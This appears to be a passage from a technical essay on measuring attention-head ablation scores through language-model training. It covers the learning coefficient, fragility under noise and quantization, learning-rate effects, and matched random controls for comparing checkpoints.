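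The model's overall method was more stable than the heads that carried it out. Tigges and colleagues split the model's solution to indirect object identification into three steps. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads they had identified by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly promote the right name or suppress the wrong one. It didn't shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. A falling score for one head therefore doesn't mean that the model is abandoning the method.

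Tigges and colleagues observed this stability only after the mechanism had formed, because they started the analysis once every type of head was present. They warn that circuits found at early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are "generally not meaningful". They search for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. If the intact model's logit for the right name is only 0.05 higher than for the wrong one, a circuit passes with a difference of 0.04, which an almost arbitrary set of components might achieve.

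To track heads, they combined ablation with tests of what each head does, such as whether it copies the name it attends to. These tests don't require the model to succeed at the whole task, so they can detect a working head before the rest of the mechanism has formed.

### The refined local learning coefficient

Another way to follow a head through training is to change its weights slightly instead of removing its output. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) does this in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. The refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the loss low.

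Hold the rest of the model fixed, and let V(t) be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights that change the loss by less than t. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂(V(t/2)/V(t)), in the limit as t approaches 0

λ is the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance t is halved. If the loss rises with the square of each of d weights, the volume is proportional to t^(d/2) and λ is d/2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. Researchers can't calculate the volume for a real head, so Wang and colleagues estimated λ by sampling settings near the trained weights, favouring those with a low loss, and multiplying the average rise in loss by a constant.

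The heads' curves were similar early in training but later separated into groups that matched the heads' functions. Heads that memorised many common word sequences ended with high coefficients, while induction heads had lower ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the lower coefficients as a sign that induction heads follow a simpler rule. A low coefficient therefore does not show that a head is unimportant.

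The coefficient can also be measured on one kind of text, such as computer code. The two induction heads ended with nearly the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. The code measurements also indicated that the heads had formed several thousand steps apart. Wang and colleagues confirmed this gap by ablating each head and tracking the token-loss difference.

Zero, mean and resample ablation scores mostly followed curves of the same shape throughout training. Ablation was better than the coefficient at revealing that head 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training, when it attended to spaces. The coefficient was better at distinguishing one of the induction heads and a head that attends to the current token. Ablation also takes less computation, so the coefficient is more useful as a second measurement than as a replacement.

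The coefficient has a serious weakness in a model that hasn't learned the behaviour, because the estimate assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss. Wang and colleagues say this is unlikely during training, and they trust the order of the heads more than the values. The assumption was false on Sahasrabudhe's plateau, where the loss curved downwards in at least one direction. The coefficient doesn't avoid the floor effect either. If the model ignores the selector, small changes to the weights that will later carry the selector have almost no effect on the loss.

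Wang and colleagues ablated each head by replacing its output with its mean, then examined the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most to identify what the head did. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By step 50,000, head 1:0 had taken over this role, though it had shown no earlier involvement. Head 0:7 first completed words such as "transactions" and later helped to match brackets. A head's average score would miss such changes if its old and new roles reduced the loss by similar amounts.

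### What a near-zero early score can mean

Before interpreting a low score, the researcher should check that the intact model does better on the task with the relevant information than without it. If shuffling that information doesn't change the loss, one would expect almost any component to score low. Other explanations for a low score require different tests.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
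|---|---|---|
| The component has no function yet | Ablate it on broad text and other tasks, alone and in groups | Scores stay near zero throughout |
| It has a function that the model can't use yet | Transplant the missing parts from a later checkpoint, then ablate it again | Its score rises |
| Many components share the function | Ablate the likely group and matched random groups | The group's score is far above the sum of the single scores and above the controls |
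| The true effect is hidden by noise | Use more text and calculate a confidence interval | The wide interval narrows and excludes zero |

In a model with no induction heads, a head that already attends to the previous token may score near zero on repeated text because no later head uses its output. Patching in an induction head's attention pattern would hide the earlier head's contribution, as pattern-preserving ablation does. Transplanting an induction head's weights from another checkpoint is a better test, because the transplanted head has to compute its own pattern. If the earlier head's score then rose, that would be strong evidence that its function was already present but unused. A lack of change would mean little, because the transplanted weights may not fit the model's internal representations.

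When all the scores are small, noise can easily obscure the differences between them. Suppose the difference between two heads' effects has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across answers. Distinguishing L0H3's 0.019 from the runner-up's 0.012 would then take about 800 answers, because the standard error has to be at most half the 0.007 gap. Even a precise measurement would apply only to that trained model. Testing whether heads that lead early usually become important requires several seeds. The comparison should follow the leading head in each run, because heads with the same number don't correspond across seeds.

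It is hardest to establish that a component has no function yet, because a researcher can't test every possible task. Even if this explanation is correct at one checkpoint, it may not hold at the next. Head 1:0, for example, had no visible role in predicting "ago" until it took over that prediction.

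## Comparing scores between earlier and later checkpoints

A head's ablation score can rise during training even if the head does exactly what it did before, because the whole model may have become easier to disturb. For example, if a head's score is 0.02 nats at an early checkpoint and 0.30 nats at the end of training, the head may have taken on a bigger role, or removing almost any component may now do more harm.

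Most of the evidence that models become more fragile during training comes from experiments that add random noise to the weights or round them, rather than from ablation.

### Random noise does more harm after longer training

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They added Gaussian noise to every weight and measured the rise in perplexity on held-out text. They scaled the noise in each layer to the spread of that layer's weights before training, so models of the same size got equal noise however long they had trained. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise raised its perplexity. With strong noise, this damage eventually outgrew the benefit of further training, so the noisy models' perplexity rose with more training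 tokens.

The effect must also grow in nats. The rise in perplexity is the baseline perplexity times (e^s − 1), where s is the increase in loss. Longer training lowered the baseline while the rise grew, so s must have grown too. For example, if the baseline falls from 30 to 25 while the rise grows from 3 to 5, s goes from 0.095 to 0.182 nats. The plots may already show nats. Springer and colleagues mention leaving out fine-tuning runs whose "perplexity" reached 6, which would be implausibly low for a 30-million-parameter model on web text but is a reasonable cutoff for a loss.

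The experiment doesn't show how fragility changes in models trained on too few tokens for their size, because even the shortest runs exceeded the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. The shortest run of the 30-million-parameter model used 133 tokens per parameter, and the shortest run of the 90-million-parameter model used 44. These figures exclude embedding parameters, but counting them would still leave both models above 20.

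Springer and colleagues also analysed a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. In the idealised version, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss under noise by

(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the width of the network and γ the size of the noise. The −σ² part is the improvement from learning the feature, and the 2dγ²σ part is the extra damage that noise can now do. Suppose 2dγ² = 1 and the features have strengths 3, 2 and 0.5. Learning them lowers the loss without noise by 9, 4 and 0.25, and increases the damage from noise by 3, 2 and 0.5. The third feature therefore helps the intact network but makes the noisy one worse. In this account, a model becomes more fragile simply because it has learned more that noise can spoil.

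### Quantization and the claim about undertrained models

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used it to argue that undertrained models are the more robust ones. They produced more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, mostly from Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters that had seen between 1 and 206 billion tokens. For each one they subtracted the loss of the original checkpoint from the loss of the quantized one, just as an ablation score subtracts the baseline loss. They fitted the results with

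loss increase = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and P the number of bits per weight. More training makes the damage worse, while more parameters or more bits reduce it.

For a model with 1 billion parameters at 4 bits per weight, the formula gives a loss increase of 0.020 nats after 20 billion training tokens and 0.066 nats after 200 billion. Training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the loss increase by 10^0.5251, or about 3.4, whatever the model's size and the number of bits per weight.

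Unlike the noise experiment, this one covers models undertrained by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The 12-billion-parameter model had been trained on only 17 tokens per parameter at the last checkpoint used. Quantizing it to 3 bits per weight did negligible harm at checkpoints up to about 100 billion tokens, and clear harm after that.

Ouyang and colleagues propose using the loss increase from quantization to gauge how fully a model has been trained. They suggest that a model is probably undertrained if quantizing it barely raises its loss. They estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion training tokens before 4-bit quantization raised its loss by 0.2 nats.

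The weak point of this comparison is that the checkpoints for each model size come from a single training run. A later checkpoint has seen more tokens and is also further into the learning-rate schedule, when each update is smaller. Ouyang and colleagues' explanation doesn't separate these two factors either. They observe that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, and argue that rounding pushes the late weights outside the narrow range in which they have recently moved, but a lower learning rate would also narrow that range.

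### Token count or learning rate

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate is the main cause of rising quantization error. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from public training runs, including SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens before it decayed. The error rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and then rose far higher when the learning rate began to fall. The number of tokens alone doesn't easily explain this pattern.

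They also trained their own 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and let the rate decay to zero from several points along the way. This gave finished models with budgets from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and all of them had similar quantization errors. (Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues divide the rise in loss by the baseline loss. Since the baseline fell with more tokens, a level error in their units means a level or slightly falling one in nats.)

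Two of their other results fit the same explanation. Models trained at a higher learning rate lost less to quantization than models with a similar loss trained at a lower one. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, instead of letting the learning rate decay, produced a model with a lower loss at 3 bits per weight than any of the decayed models, although it was worse before quantization.

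The likely mechanism involves sharpness, which is the curvature of the loss around the current weights in the direction where it curves upwards most. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηh)x. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η, because above that each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away. The learning rate therefore limits how sharp a region the model can settle in, and halving the rate doubles the limit. Small random noise in the weights increases the loss in proportion to the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

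This limit is exact only for plain gradient descent on a simple loss, but language models behave similarly. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that at a constant learning rate, a version of sharpness adapted to the usual optimiser rises to a threshold and then fluctuates around it. In the 160-million-parameter model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the sum of the curvatures stayed stable at a constant rate and jumped when the rate decayed. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) also argue that the decay makes the pretrained model sharper, so that later fine-tuning erases more of what the model had learned.

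The results of Springer and colleagues are a problem for the simplest version of this account. To remove learning rate as a confounder, they used the same peak learning rate for every training budget and let it fall to zero in every run. The longer runs still produced more fragile models, and the final learning rate can't explain that because it was the same in all of them.

Longer training runs might end in sharper regions of the loss because they spend more time at low learning rates. Springer and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over almost the whole run. With their settings, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for the last 18% of training, which is about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest.

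Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues repeated an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With cosine schedules, they too found that the quantization error grew noticeably with the token budget. With a constant learning rate followed by a decay, the error grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. The two groups therefore disagree less about the data than their conclusions suggest. It is still uncertain whether more tokens would make a model more fragile if the schedule gave it no extra time at low learning rates.

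### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would train models at a constant learning rate for different numbers of tokens, then decay the rate to the same final value over the same number of tokens for every model. If the longer-trained models were still more fragile, the token count itself would matter. If they weren't, the growth in fragility in earlier experiments probably came from the learning-rate schedule. A second set of runs with equal token budgets and decays of different lengths would measure the schedule's effect separately.

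It's unclear how close Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues came to this. They say the decay lasted 1,900 steps and also that it took up 10% of training, but both can't be true of their 190,000-step run. If the decay had a fixed length, their 160-million-parameter result is good evidence against a separate effect of tokens, at least in that range. If it was always 10% of training, the longer runs spent more time at low learning rates and still were no more fragile, which would be even stronger evidence against a large effect of tokens.

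The experiment should also apply both noise and quantization to the same models. Springer and colleagues fixed the size of their noise in advance, whereas the rounding errors from quantization depend on how widely a model's weights are spread after training. If training widens that spread, quantization disturbs the later model more, even if that model is no more fragile.

### Training models to be less fragile

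Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that long training doesn't have to make models so fragile. They trained models with a method that steers them towards flatter regions of the loss. At each step, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but using the method only while the learning rate decays adds about 10% and keeps much of the benefit.

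In 60-million-parameter models trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantization raised the loss by 0.14 nats after ordinary training and by 0.08 after sharpness-aware training. At the largest training budgets, up to 192 billion tokens, sharpness-aware training cut this increase by a factor of two to three. Before quantization, the sharpness-aware models were no better than the ordinary ones and sometimes slightly worse.

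Watts and colleagues also took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, with or without the sharpness-aware method. After 4-bit quantization, the sharpness-aware version's average score on ten benchmarks fell 40% less than the ordinary version's. That figure depends heavily on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the ordinary model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the sharpness-aware one from 42.5 to 35.2. GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the quantized models' averages.

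These results undermine the use of quantization damage to gauge how much training a model has had, because two models with the same size and token count can differ by a factor of two or three in how much quantization hurts them. Choosing checkpoints with similar baseline losses doesn't ensure that they are equally fragile either. When Watts and colleagues compared models with equal loss before fine-tuning, the sharpness-aware ones forgot less afterwards.

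The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over tokens and learning rates, though. The ordinary models became more fragile with more tokens, even when the learning rate was held constant and then decayed. But Watts and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate for each budget, and in the 60-million-parameter models it fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. They also set the decay to 10% of training, so it was 16 times longer in the longest run than in the shortest. Their tests show that a lower peak and a longer decay both increase quantization damage.

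### Do ablation scores grow in the same way?

Noise and quantization change every weight slightly, whereas ablation removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. A model can become more sensitive to noise and quantization without becoming more sensitive to ablation.

Suppose each hidden unit in the linear network carries one feature. Removing the unit for the strongest feature, with σ = 3, raises the loss by 9 when the network has learned only that feature, and still raises it by 9 after the network has learned the other two, even though the damage from noise grows throughout. Transformers are not linear, and later layers that depend on a head's output could make its removal more harmful as training goes on, so this example shows only that growing damage from noise doesn't imply a growing ablation score.

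Measuring curvature doesn't make scores from earlier and later checkpoints comparable, because curvature describes only how the loss responds to small changes. Springer and colleagues found that strong noise raised the loss well above what the curvature predicted, while Watts and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually raised it less than predicted. Removing a whole head is another kind of large change, so its effect on the loss could be larger or smaller than predicted.

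No published study appears to have measured ablation scores in models trained with different token budgets, each with a full learning-rate decay. Springer et al. and Watts et al. both leave pruning, the technique in this literature most similar to ablation, to future work. The available ablation studies follow checkpoints within single runs, where token count and learning rate may change together.

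Those studies don't show every score rising. In the two-layer transformer that Wang and colleagues followed through training, the scores of a head that attends to the current token rose and then fell. The scores of head 0:0 were unusually high for much of training but eventually dropped to about the level of similar heads in its layer. If growing fragility had been the main influence on these scores, they should have kept rising. But the model was tiny, and fragility may matter more in larger models or after a learning-rate decay.

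The rise was closer to general in Sahasrabudhe's selector task, where the scores of all four first-layer heads grew after the transition. Head L0H3's score more than doubled, but its proportional lead over the runner-up did not grow, so the increase alone doesn't show that the head became more specialised. At K = 10, its score was about 1.08 times the runner-up's both during and after the transition, and at K = 20 its lead shrank from 61% to 2%. The general rise may reflect fragility, or the whole layer may have become more useful.

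### A fair comparison

To compare checkpoints, a researcher should use the same text at each one and subtract the intact model's loss from the ablated model's loss at that checkpoint. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* does this token by token. The researcher should also report the intact model's performance next to every score, because it doesn't always improve with training. In Xu's retrieval experiment, the intact model got about 98% of the answers right at step 800 but only 84% at step 4,000. If an ablation left accuracy at 15% at both checkpoints, the drop would be about 83 percentage points at step 800 and 69 at step 4,000.

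The replacement rule should also stay the same, but the researcher has to recompute the values at each checkpoint. A mean or optimal constant from the final model may be far outside the range that a head produces at an early checkpoint, and inserting it there would add a spoofing effect. Zero ablation needs no recomputing, but it can produce a false trend. Suppose the loss is a squared error and a head's output keeps a variance of 1 while its mean grows from 1 to 3. The zero-ablation score rises from 2 to 10, but the mean-ablation score stays at 1 because the head carries no more information than before.

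The learning rate is harder to match. The cleanest method is to train each checkpoint for a short extra period, with the same number of tokens each time, while the rate decays to zero, and then ablate the resulting models. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can compare only checkpoints from a phase with a constant rate. The riskiest comparison is between a checkpoint from the middle of such a phase and the finished model. SmolLM3's quantization error rose suddenly in that interval, and ablation scores could jump there too without any head changing its role. With a cosine schedule, the rate differs at every checkpoint after the warm-up, so the researcher can't use a trend in the scores to separate the effect of tokens from that of the learning rate.

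One training run isn't enough to support a claim about training in general. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes small perturbations made at different checkpoints, after which training continued. After 1,000 steps, 75% of the model's outputs were still unchanged when the perturbation was made at one checkpoint, but none were when it was made at another. The contrast appeared in all three random seeds, though its timing and size varied. In a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model, the sensitive and insensitive checkpoints were only 500 steps apart. These perturbations aren't ablations, but the result is a good reason to test several neighbouring checkpoints as well as several seeds, since a single pair of checkpoints could include an unusually fragile one.

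Every score needs a matched random control from the same checkpoint. Rivière and Trott likewise compared their target heads with other heads at each checkpoint. The control sets should stay the same across checkpoints, so that a change in their scores can't come from drawing different components.

The invented numbers below show why the control matters. All scores are in nats.

| Case | Early: target | Early: control | Late: target | Late: control | Early ratio | Late ratio |
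|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores grow | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| Mainly the target's score grows | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2 | 15 |
| Only the control's score grows | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.5 |

In the first case, the target's and the control's scores both rise fifteenfold. Removing the target is twice as harmful as removing a random set at both checkpoints, so specificity does not increase. In the second case, the target's score rises by the same amount but the control's hardly changes, so the target has become more important than other components. In the third case, the target's score stays the same, but the target becomes less important relative to the rest of the model.

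Subtracting the control isn't enough here. In the first case, the excess score also rises fifteenfold, from 0.01 to 0.15 nats. If a more fragile model multiplies every score by the same factor, dividing the component's score by the control's removes that factor. If fragility instead adds the same amount to every score, the difference is the better measure. Since nobody has established which assumption is more accurate, researchers should report both the component's score and the control's so that readers can calculate either measure.

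Early ratios are also much less precise. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.005 nats, the standard error of the ratio is about 1.1 for the early ratio of 2 and about 0.07 for the late one. The early data would then be consistent with no difference between target and control, or with a ratio of 4. Reducing the early ratio's standard error to 0.2 would take about 31 times as many tokens.

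Even a precise and constant ratio doesn't prove that the component's role has stayed the same, because the components in the random sets are also trained and may have become more useful along with it. Direct tests of the head's behaviour, like those of Tigges and colleagues, can help distinguish this shared gain in usefulness from growing fragility.
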